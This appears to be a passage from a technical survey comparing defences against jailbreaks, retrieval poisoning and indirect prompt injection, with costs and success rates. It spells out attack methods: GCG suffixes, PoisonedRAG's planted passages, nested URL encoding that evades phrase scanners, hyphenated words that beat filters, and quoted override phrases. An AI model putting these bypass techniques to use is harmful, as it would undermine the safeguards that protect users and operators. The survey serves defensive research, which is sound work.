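1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a small share of the characters in each, for example 5%. The changes can be insertions, replacements throughout the text ("swaps"), or replacements within one block (a "patch").
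2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Use a judge to label each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. Take the majority label.
5. Return one randomly chosen answer that has this label.

The defence alters the whole prompt because it does not detect whether there is a suffix or where it is. All five steps happen while the model is in use, not during training as Shaw and colleagues wrote.

For the GCG attacks, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any answer without one counted as jailbroken. This includes harmless answers to ordinary questions, so the vote is in effect on whether to refuse. The judge can be wrong when the characters change so much that the model replies that the question makes no sense, because a reply with no refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

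As with RanMASK, the vote helps only if most copies get a safe answer. Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee, but it is much weaker than a RanMASK certificate because it assumes that an attack fails once a known number of characters in the suffix have changed.

With N copies, the cost is approximately

C = N(c_f + c_J)

where c_J is the cost of judging one answer. Checking for refusal phrases takes almost no computation, so ten copies need about ten times as much as an undefended model. The delay grows much more slowly because a graphics processor can answer several copies together. Going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from 3.54 to 4.16 seconds on Vicuna and from 3.29 to 4.38 seconds on Llama 2, although the model wrote five times as many answers.

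Robey and colleagues argue that the attack takes more computation than the defence. GCG makes about 256,000 calls to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically makes 20 or fewer to defend against it. But the attacker only has to find the suffix once and may be able to reuse it on other models, whereas the operator makes extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones. If SmoothLLM makes ten copies of each prompt, the nine extra calls per prompt add up to 256,000 after about 28,000 prompts, which a popular service would receive quickly.

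Using just two copies of the prompt, with 10% of the characters swapped, reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both.

A perplexity filter gives similar protection against these suffixes with far less computation. In a test on four models, GCG succeeded 23.75% of the time on average without a defence, 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, an attack that produces readable prompts. It reduced PAIR's average success rate from 53% to 21.25%, while the filter reduced it to 35.75%.

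### The loss of answer quality

Changing characters at random also makes models less accurate on ordinary questions. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With ten copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 62.1% with swaps and to 67.0% with patches. Doubling the computation by using twenty copies raised these figures only to 64.3% and 70.3%.

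On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2% with swaps. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model went from somewhat better than guessing to slightly worse, although Robey and colleagues describe the scores on this test as particularly close.

To avoid the loss, they also propose labelling a prompt as jailbroken only if all N answers are jailbroken, and otherwise returning the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that this restored performance on ordinary instructions without weakening the defence. However, the rule as published would also return the harmful answer to many attacked prompts, because the model refuses most of their altered copies. The reported results therefore probably come from a different rule.

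### Paraphrasing or summarising the copies

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the random character changes with edits meant to preserve meaning. Their method, SemanticSmooth, has the target model rewrite each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways, including correcting spelling, paraphrasing, summarising and translating. In the full version, a small trained network chooses the edits for each prompt, and it tends to choose summaries for attacks and light corrections for ordinary prompts.

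Each defence in this section still lets through some fluent prompts and some that attackers adapt to it. The next table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, with ten copies for each voting method. The static attacks all worked on the undefended model. For the adaptive test, Ji and colleagues ran PAIR again with each defence in place. The last two columns show how often the model's answers followed explicit instructions, such as a required format, and the model's win rate.

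| Defence | Model calls | GCG, static | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | Instructions followed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| One paraphrase | 2 | 20% | 36% | 70% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 10 | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 10 | 8% | 54% | 52% | 29.2% | 70.1% |
| Ten paraphrases | 20 | 12% | 40% | 64% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
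| Ten summaries | 20 | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| SemanticSmooth, chosen edits | 20 | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% | 84.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 21 | 0% | 10% | 28% | 22.9% | 62.8% |

The number of calls is based on the settings Ji and colleagues used and excludes the judge. Their judge was GPT-3.5, which adds ten calls to each voting method, so SemanticSmooth needs about 30 calls for each prompt. The calls differ in length, since a rewritten prompt is usually shorter than an answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds that an operator who relies on a second model to judge or paraphrase may have to defend that model too.

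Paraphrasing gave little protection against PAIR, an adaptive attack. One paraphrase reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 70%, and ten paraphrases reduced it to 64%. Summarising works better because it removes more of the text around the request, but it also removes instructions that ordinary users wanted the model to follow. Choosing an edit for each prompt avoids much of this loss.

These results come from only 50 harmful requests, so a difference of four percentage points is two requests. Ji and colleagues also trained the network on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test, which may have improved its results in those columns. But it also did well on data it had not seen in training, where its win rate stayed close to that of the undefended model and it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, another attack with readable prompts, from 90% to 42% in the adaptive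 test.

Paraphrasing can also preserve a part of an attack that looks like nonsense. Ji and colleagues found that the suffix had disappeared in only 17 of 100 paraphrases of GCG prompts. In the others, the paraphraser had turned it into a readable instruction. When people saw an answer to a GCG prompt and two such paraphrases, they picked the paraphrase that matched the attack 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The suffixes therefore seem to carry some meaning for the model, and a paraphraser may keep it.

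### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, which looks for a harmful request hidden by added text. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as safe or harmful. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. The system rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

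If the filter flags a harmful request, it will also flag that request with up to d tokens added to the end, whatever those tokens are, because one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this as 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task.

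The guarantee becomes expensive when the added tokens can be anywhere. If an attacker may add up to d tokens at any positions in a prompt that is n tokens long in total, the filter has to check

1 + C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

versions. The table applies the method to a prompt of 50 tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens erased | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
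| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 20,876 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | About 114 trillion |

Kumar and colleagues tested the scattered case with DistilBERT. Checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds when allowing for two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. They name running time as the method's main limitation. Faster hardware would not help much, since each additional token multiplies the number of checks.

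More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a safe prompt 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would reject 2.1% of safe prompts and 811 would reject 56%. The real increase is smaller because the checked versions of a prompt are so similar. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, and it still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when checking for a block of up to 30 tokens.

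The loss depends heavily on the filter and the prompts. Kumar and colleagues used safe prompts written by ChatGPT, and even their Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of them when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Ji and colleagues used Vicuna as its own filter on more varied instructions, and its win rate fell from 86.9% to 62.8%.

The guarantee does not cover changes to the harmful request itself or additions longer than d tokens, so PAIR's 28% success rate in Ji and colleagues' adaptive test does not contradict it.

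Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens and took less than 0.03 seconds. A 30% sample would often miss the exact original request, so removing part of a suffix must usually be enough to expose the attack. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. It detected over 94% in under 0.06 seconds and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. The tests were static, because the suffixes targeted the safety filter and not the erasing procedure.

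### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures so far come from chat models released in 2023, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Later studies mostly confirm the differences in overhead. In *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails, the perplexity filter added negligible delay, while most other guardrails added up to half a second. SmoothLLM was the least effective in its comparison group, with an attack success rate of 30.3% and a relatively high rate of false alarms. It used almost no extra memory because it needs little beyond the target model. According to *Breaking the Assumptions*, SmoothLLM still multiplies the number of model calls by N and measurably reduces quality on ordinary prompts.

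*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the list of refusal phrases that SmoothLLM used as its judge with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. This improved SmoothLLM's performance but required a second large model and about ten more model runs for each prompt.

The same paper proposes detecting attacks from the target model's output scores in a single run. On Vicuna, this caught 99% of GCG prompts and 79.3% of PAIR prompts but also flagged 12.5% of ordinary instructions. Also using values from inside the model cut false alarms to 0.25% and raised detection of PAIR to 90.8%, but detection of PAP, another attack that uses readable prompts, fell from 84% to 64%. One run can therefore detect many attacks that SmoothLLM needs ten answers to resist, but the lower false-alarm rate requires access to the model's internal values.

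An operator could also run SmoothLLM only on prompts that a perplexity filter flags. This would avoid most of the extra calls, but SmoothLLM would no longer defend against attacks that the filter misses, which is the main reason to use it. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the filter reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 82% to 81%, so nearly all the successful readable attacks would bypass SmoothLLM.

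## Cleaning documents and retrieved text before a model uses them, from 2024

Chat models often read text that their users neither wrote nor checked. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model as context. This lets the model use information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but anyone who can add a passage to the collection may be able to change the answer.

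A RAG system consists of a database of passages, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, selects the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and passes them to the model. Similarity measures how relevant a passage is but not whether it is true, so a false passage about the right subject can rank as high as a true one.

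### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false passages in such databases. A planted passage has to meet two conditions: the retriever must select it, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Their attack handles the two separately:

1. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook".
2. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model gives this answer when it reads only that passage, and tries again if it does not.
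3. The attacker puts the question itself in front of the passage, which makes the whole text very similar to the question.

The attacker needs no access to the retriever or the model, and writing each passage takes about two calls to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per targeted question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. The language model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, three standard question sets. Without step 3, the success rate on Natural Questions was only 69%.

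They then tested four defences. The first has a language model paraphrase the question before retrieval, so that it no longer matches the copy in the planted passages. This lowered the success rates only to 87%, 93% and 79%. Retrievers compare meaning, which a good paraphrase barely changes. On HotpotQA, the retriever still found every planted passage.

Paraphrasing the database would take too much computation, so Zou and colleagues did not do it. An operator could paraphrase only the five retrieved passages, which would take five rewrites per question, but faithful paraphrases would preserve any false statements in those passages.

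The second defence rejects passages with high perplexity. Thresholds that caught most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the ordinary ones, because GPT-4 wrote the planted text fluently and the question added to it is normal English. The exact curves are hard to interpret because cl100k_base, named in the paper as the model that computed perplexity, is a tokeniser and assigns no probabilities, but the explanation for the overlap makes sense without them.

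The third removes duplicates by computing a SHA-256 hash of each text, a short code that changes completely if even one character changes, and deleting texts with the same code. This didn't change any attack success rate, because GPT-4 had written each passage separately and the five passages made the same false claim in different words. A filter for near-duplicates might detect that they all begin with the same question, but the attacker could vary the question's wording too.

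### Retrieving more passages

The fourth defence in *PoisonedRAG*, "knowledge expansion", retrieves more passages for each question. If the attacker has planted five passages and the system retrieves 50, at least 45 come from other sources. On HotpotQA, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 41%. When the attacker also knew the retriever's weights, the rate fell from 94% to 43%.

The defence makes every input longer, even for questions that nobody has attacked. With 100-word passages, the model reads 5,000 words per question instead of 500, which raises c_f in the cost formula. The attacker can respond by planting more passages. Keeping 25 planted passages down to a tenth of the context would take 250 retrieved passages, and the attacker has to plant the extra 20 only once.

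*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. This would make the attack much less practical for well-documented facts. The claim is compatible with the 41% success rate at 50 passages, since most of the 45 passages that weren't planted may be about the right subject without answering the question. If so, retrieving more passages helps mainly when it adds passages that contain the correct answer, and it offers little protection for obscure questions that only one or two genuine documents cover.

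### A sanitiser frozen before the test

Documents can also carry instructions, such as a sentence in a job application that tells the model to recommend the candidate. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attack arrives in the data rather than the user's request. A simple sanitiser removes sentences that match a list of known phrases, so it catches only instructions that use those phrases.

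Khan and P (2026), in the Intel study *Antares-Smaug*, measured how well such rules work on attacks that were not used to design them. The target was Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several named options. A company might use it to sort support tickets, with software acting on the result before anyone reads the ticket.

The test used 566 synthetic items and 81 attack conditions, each a fixed edit to an item. Of the conditions, 18 belonged to four "build" families available for designing the defences, 49 belonged to nine held-out families, and 14 were controls. Khan and P wrote one sanitiser from the build families alone and recorded a hash of its code before they had any held-out results. It removes zero-width spaces, converts Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, collapses words repeated three times, and deletes sentences with phrases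 such as "ignore the previous instructions" or "the correct label".

They wrote a second, "informed" sanitiser with the full list of attacks in mind. It applies Unicode NFKC normalisation, removes more kinds of invisible character and accent, and deletes a wider range of sentences. The table gives results for a version of Laya that they fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. Each percentage is the share of correct answers that an attack changed to the attacker's chosen option or, for character edits and neutral floods, to any wrong option.

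| Attacks | Used to design the frozen sanitiser | No defence | Frozen | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and leaked labels | Yes | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and neutral floods | Yes | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| New commands, fake chat markup, claims of authority | No | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Unicode tricks | No | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Disguised commands | No | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
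| Edited option descriptions and decoy options | No | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| New floods of text | No | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitiser cut attack success by 72% on commands and leaked labels, two of the four attack families it was built from, but by only 27% on the new sentence attacks. The 72% figure overstates how well it handled the attacks it was built from, because it leaves out the other two families, character noise and floods. Across all four, the reduction was about 54%.

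The new sentences got through because they worked without the listed phrases. One held-out attack was a claim that a senior reviewer had already checked the ticket and confirmed the label. In the control tests, a command that named no option changed the answer only 2.0% of the time, so much of the attack's effect comes from naming the option. A list of command phrases therefore targets a part of the attack that the attacker can replace.

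The informed sanitiser nearly eliminated the damage from Unicode tricks, but floods succeeded more often with it than without it. This may be because it removes duplicate sentences. In a separate test, one copy of an injected sentence succeeded 30% of the time and eight copies only 18%, so removing the repeats could make some floods more effective.

Like the earlier Unicode rules, the sanitisers take little computation, and neither changed overall accuracy on ordinary items, which was 87.1%. They could do more harm to real documents, because the frozen list includes "override" and "expected output", and a genuine bug report may well use both. Deleting the sentences that contain these phrases could remove the customer's main point.

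### Choosing the best of 34 strings

The figures in the table are averages over fixed attacks. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities could try several strings on the same item and keep the best. Khan and P simulated this with 34 held-out strings:

| System | Average string | Best of 5 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 23.2% | 53.9% | 87.0% |
| With the frozen sanitiser | 18.3% | 48.6% | 84.2% |
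| With the informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Model trained on the build attacks | 5.3% | 15.0% | 57.9% |
| The same model with the informed sanitiser | 2.8% | 9.5% | 34.6% |

When the attacker uses the best of 34 strings, the frozen sanitiser lowers the attack success rate by less than three percentage points. Retraining works much better against sentence attacks. Training on the build attacks cut the success rate of new sentence attacks to 3.4%, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on the same number of unchanged examples. But it reduced the success rate of Unicode and neutral flood attacks only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Rules and retraining cover different weaknesses, so combining them works better than using either alone.

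Khan and P also tried a check that deletes the option names from the text and measures how much the model's answer changes. It flagged 67% of successful held-out attacks and 8% of ordinary items from an unfamiliar set of labels and other languages. The check requires a second call to the model and did no better than chance at recognising character edits.

The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. One language model wrote the items and their labels, a second agreed with 94–99% of the labels, and every version of Laya shares one underlying network. The attack families were small and handwritten. Khan and P also devised the held-out attacks themselves before freezing the sanitiser, so attacks devised by other people might have succeeded more often. They did not test RAG systems or models that write text.

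### Encodings inside encodings

A phrase list also fails if the attacker encodes the phrase. Web addresses can represent any character as a percent sign and a two-digit code, so "pay" becomes "%70%61%79". The percent sign has a code of its own, 25, so the attacker can encode the result again:

1. The scanner reads "%2570%2561%2579" and finds no suspicious word.
2. It decodes the text once, gets "%70%61%79", and again finds nothing.
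3. It decodes once more, gets "pay", and can now match the word.
4. Another pass changes nothing, so the scanner stops.

Text with L layers of encoding needs L + 1 scans, one of the original and one after each decoding step. Scanning only the final version can miss text that an earlier scan would have recognised, because a decoding step can damage it.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) list what their scanner covers. It checks product descriptions before they reach a software agent that makes purchases for people.

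| Disguise | Does the scanner catch it? |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, full-width letters | Yes |
| Zero-width characters | Yes |
| HTML character codes, HTML comments, code blocks | Yes |
| Instructions in six languages other than English | Yes |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly, unless it first joins the pieces |
| Base64 (a way to write any data in plain letters and digits) | No, unless it decodes first |
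| URL encoding, as in "pay" above | No, unless it decodes first |
| Double URL encoding, or compressed text inside Base64 | Not tested |

For the last row, Louck and colleagues recommend applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning at each level. Their scanner takes 15.6 milliseconds on average, so a text with two layers of encoding would take about 47 milliseconds, plus the decoding time. A call to a language model takes far longer, by their estimate hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. But a short compressed text can expand to a very large one, so an operator also has to limit the decoding depth and the output size. Anything beyond those limits goes unscanned unless the system rejects it.

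Decoding a copy for the scanner and leaving the document unchanged is safer, because decoding may break a link that contains "%20" or garble ordinary words that happen to be valid Base64. Even without decoding, the scanner makes mistakes. It blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts but 6 of 50 more varied texts, including Hebrew policy documents and code examples.

### Deleting instructions with a language model

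A language model can recognise an instruction that isn't on any list. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) studied first detecting injected documents and then removing the instructions from them. Removal matters because blocking a whole document can stop an agent from working. In one test with GPT-4o, a detector that blocked suspicious text stopped every attack but reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.1% to 7.2%.

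Three filters from 2025 clean documents in different ways. *PromptArmor* (2025) asks an existing chat model to check a document for injections and copy out any it finds. The system then deletes the closest match to the copied text from the document.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out the whole document without the injection. DataFilter also reads the user's request, which helps it keep harmless commands, such as the items in an emailed to-do list that the user may want to see.

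Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (*CommandSans*, 2025) trained a much smaller model to identify which tokens are part of an instruction to an AI system. The filter deletes those tokens. It is designed to keep instructions addressed to people, such as "mail your application to my office".

The following results are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking. The attack presents its instruction as an important message from the user. The last column is my estimate for a 5,000-token document with a 50-token injection.

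| Filter | Attack success | Change in ordinary performance | Tokens the filter writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, using GPT-4.1 | 42.2% → 2.5% | Average loss of 4.1 points on two benchmarks | About 50 |
| DataFilter | 42.2% → 0.2% | Average loss of 1.0 point on two benchmarks | About 5,000 |
| CommandSans, later version | 34.7% → 3.5% | From a gain of 8.3 points to a loss of 5.2, depending on the target model | None |

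The first two rows come from the same experiment, though Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor without its original code. On another benchmark, 11.2% of basic attacks on GPT-4o got past PromptArmor and 2.0% got past DataFilter. The CommandSans row comes from a separate experiment with a lower starting rate, so it can't be ranked against the other two.

### Delay

A model writing 100 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, would take about 50 seconds to copy out the 5,000-token document, but only half a second to write out the injection alone. Either way, it also needs time to read the document. An agent that opens ten documents one after another would wait for each one. DataFilter also filters structured data, treating each key and value separately so that the result remains valid. A record with 50 fields therefore needs 100 short runs, although a processor can handle many of them at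 once.

CommandSans processes all the tokens in a stretch of text at once and generates no text. Its later version has 279 million parameters and splits long documents into overlapping windows, so it processes each token about twice. By the estimate used earlier for the rewriters, it needs around 5.6 × 10¹² operations for 5,000 tokens, about 29 times fewer than DataFilter's 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Das and colleagues describe CommandSans as fast but give no timings.

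*CausalArmor* (2026) saves computation by having a language model clean only the passages that an earlier check has flagged. It also erases some of the agent's earlier reasoning, because an agent that has already written down a plan based on the injection may carry out that plan even after the injected text is removed. A filter that runs before the agent reads each document avoids this problem, but it has to check every document.

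### False deletions

Early versions of DataFilter, a filter that rewrites documents, sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the document, because language models learn to continue text. Wang and colleagues countered this by training the filter on documents that broke off abruptly, with correct outputs that broke off just as abruptly. Other versions repeated the document endlessly until the researchers added a special end marker. To prevent needless deletions, they also included all 19,000 original documents, unchanged, in the training data.

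CommandSans cannot invent text, but it can delete too much. On one set of texts, 82% of its outputs exactly matched the originals, so it probably removed harmless words from up to 18% of them. Measures of overlap stayed at 0.92 or higher, so most of the changes were small. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, the success rate fell by 4.1 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Das and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness, and a difference of four or five tasks could be chance.

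*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences, using a model that classifies whether each supports, contradicts or is unrelated to the user's task. This requires no list of phrases. It is probably weakest on useful information whose connection to the task becomes clear only later in the document.

### Missed attacks

A chat model used to filter documents can itself obey an injected instruction. Das and colleagues gave GPT-4 a document that told anyone looking for instructions to skip the text between certain tags. GPT-4 skipped that text and left the real instruction in place. They chose a small labelling model partly because it can't follow instructions. *PISanitizer* (2025) uses the same weakness deliberately. Its default prompt tells a model to "Do anything you are told to do in the following context", presumably so that the model's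 response exposes the injection.

Das and colleagues also asked experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. The experts had the source code but not the model's weights, and they could see which words the filter deleted. They found two methods that worked, inserting punctuation into words (as in "se-nd" and "inst-ruction") and presenting the instruction as a compliance rule. With the filter, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 34.4% without it. Retraining the filter on damaged words reduced this to 1.7%, but that test reused attacks aimed at the earlier version.

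Removing an instruction may also leave its payload behind. In a test on questions about computer code, CommandSans, a later filter, reduced attack success only from 35.5% to 33.0%. It deleted the instructions correctly but left the malicious code that came with them.

Wang and colleagues left out attacks that a program optimises against the model, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defences. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by trial and error against seven defences, including PromptArmor and DataFilter. Khan and P cite it as one of three recent studies in which defences that almost never failed on fixed tests failed once the attacker adapted.

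Removing instructions doesn't stop attacks that use only false facts, such as the passages in PoisonedRAG. Louck and colleagues had a merchant claim that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. One of Google's Gemini models then recommended the more expensive product 73.3% of the time, although the merchant's text contained no instructions.

*SPILLWAY* (2026), a rule-based filter that makes no model calls, does cover one false claim of this kind. It replaces any statement that a payee's account has changed, and the new account number, with a harmless placeholder. This stops a common form of payment fraud, but it would also hide a genuine notice that a supplier had changed banks. Another rule looks for the exact template that a benchmark uses to mark its injections, so a good score on that benchmark would be little evidence that the filter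 stops attacks written in any other form.

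## Attackers who know the preprocessing step: why weaknesses persist

An attacker who knows the transformation T can search for inputs that T fails to neutralise. Let B be the set of texts that make the target model f give the answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs a text in B if f is undefended, or any text x for which T(x) is in B if T is applied first.

T leaves some harmful texts unchanged. A spelling corrector does not change a correctly spelt synonym, and a filter that deletes instructions does not delete a false statement of fact. T can also turn a harmless text into a harmful one. If a system checks a message for banned phrases before converting decorative Unicode letters into plain ones, a banned phrase in decorative letters passes the check and reaches the model in plain letters. Converting the letters before the check solves this problem.

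T would stop every attack only if all its outputs lay outside B. The fixed list of robot commands comes closest because someone can check each command on it, but an attacker can still make the system choose the wrong one. A rewriter that can produce any fluent text can produce the fluent texts that mislead f.

A neural network used as T can add to the damage from an attack. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* measured this for image cleaners under adaptive attack. Cleaning increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 7.51 to 18.68. Putting such a cleaner in front of an adversarially trained classifier could lower the classifier's accuracy under attack. Training the cleaner on attacks against the whole system reduced this effect but did not remove it.

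### Hidden gradients in image defences

The strongest attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Many preprocessing steps make the gradient useless. If a step rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its output, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't find adversarial examples even though they still exist.

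Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against white-box attackers but no certificates. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Two techniques did most of the work:

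1. If T returns something close to its input, the attacker runs T as usual but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient of f at the point T(x) stands in for the gradient of the whole system. It is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.
2. If T is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of T.

One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices than they had tested as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over these choices reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

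Another defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would return unchanged. The real version changed them, so the researchers needed a different attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time. A text purifier has the same limit, because the better it is at leaving natural sentences unchanged, the more likely an attack written in natural sentences is to get through.

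### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

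The table compares developers' results with those of the stronger attacks. The tests used different images and limits, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| Image preprocessing | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing, cropping or reassembling the image | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Purifying with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
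| Dropping random pixels and reconstructing them (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% |
| Blending with other images and averaging the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |

ME-Net resembles the mask-and-refill defences for text. Its original evaluation included several adaptive attacks, but none averaged over the random masks at each step. An attack that averaged over 40 masks cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the more than 40% that adversarial training achieves alone. The blending defence ended up at 42.5%, barely better than the same classifier without it.

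*Stochastic Security* reports a better result for preprocessing. Its purifier alternates between adding random noise to an image and making the image more likely under a generative model. Under an attack that used both of Athalye and colleagues' techniques, it kept 54.9% accuracy with an ordinary classifier that had not been retrained. Standard adversarial training kept 45.8%, and two improved forms kept 56.4% and 62.5%. But the purifier reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 95.3% to 84.1%. It also took 1,500 steps for each copy of an image, and stable answers needed about 150 copies, or 225,000 steps per image. With 100 steps or fewer per copy, the defence gave almost no protection.

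### Why randomness protects less than it seems to

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many random defences for images were not random enough to need a special attack. Athalye and colleagues had used 30,000 gradient computations per image against random resizing and padding, but an ordinary attack with no averaging needed only 200 and also succeeded every time.

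Adding more randomness makes attacks harder, but it also causes the classifier f to make more errors, so the developer trains f on randomly transformed inputs until it handles them accurately. If this training worked perfectly, f(T(x)) would equal f(x) for every input x and every draw of the random transformation T. The defended system would then behave exactly like the undefended one, and the same attacks would work on both.

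Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number. Inputs from one class are scattered around −1 and those from the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If the random number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move an input by up to 1, their formulas give these results:

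| System | Clean accuracy | Share of right answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random step, same classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random step, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column is the proof's measure of robustness. It rises when the defence adds randomness and falls back as training and voting restore clean accuracy. The last column, the product of the other two, stays the same. In this example, the random step looks protective only because it leaves the attacker fewer correct answers to change. Against a weaker attacker, who can move inputs by only 0.5, accuracy under attack falls from 69.1% without the defence to 63.8% with the adjusted classifier.

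Experiments on photographs showed the same pattern. When the defence applied up to six random transformations, training the model on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. Random pixel noise also protected the model less after training.

The theorem covers one simple classifier and the experiments used only images, so they don't prove that the same holds for text. The mechanism could apply to random synonym substitution, because some versions also train the classifier on substituted text. It applies less clearly to RanMASK, because a vote over copies with 90% of the words masked is a different classifier from one that reads the whole text. Gao and colleagues exempt certificates from their criticism and accept that randomness hinders attackers who can make few queries or know little about T.

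### What carries over to text

Hiding gradients matters less for text than for images. A pixel can change by a tiny amount but a word can't, so gradients are only a rough guide to which replacement will work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) still considers gradient attacks on text unreliable. Most of the classifier attacks described earlier search by querying the model instead.

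A defence can obstruct searches that rely on the model's scores by hiding those scores, as SAFER's majority vote did against TextFooler. This resembles hiding a gradient, because TextFooler could no longer use the scores to guide its search, but the harmful word combinations may well have remained.

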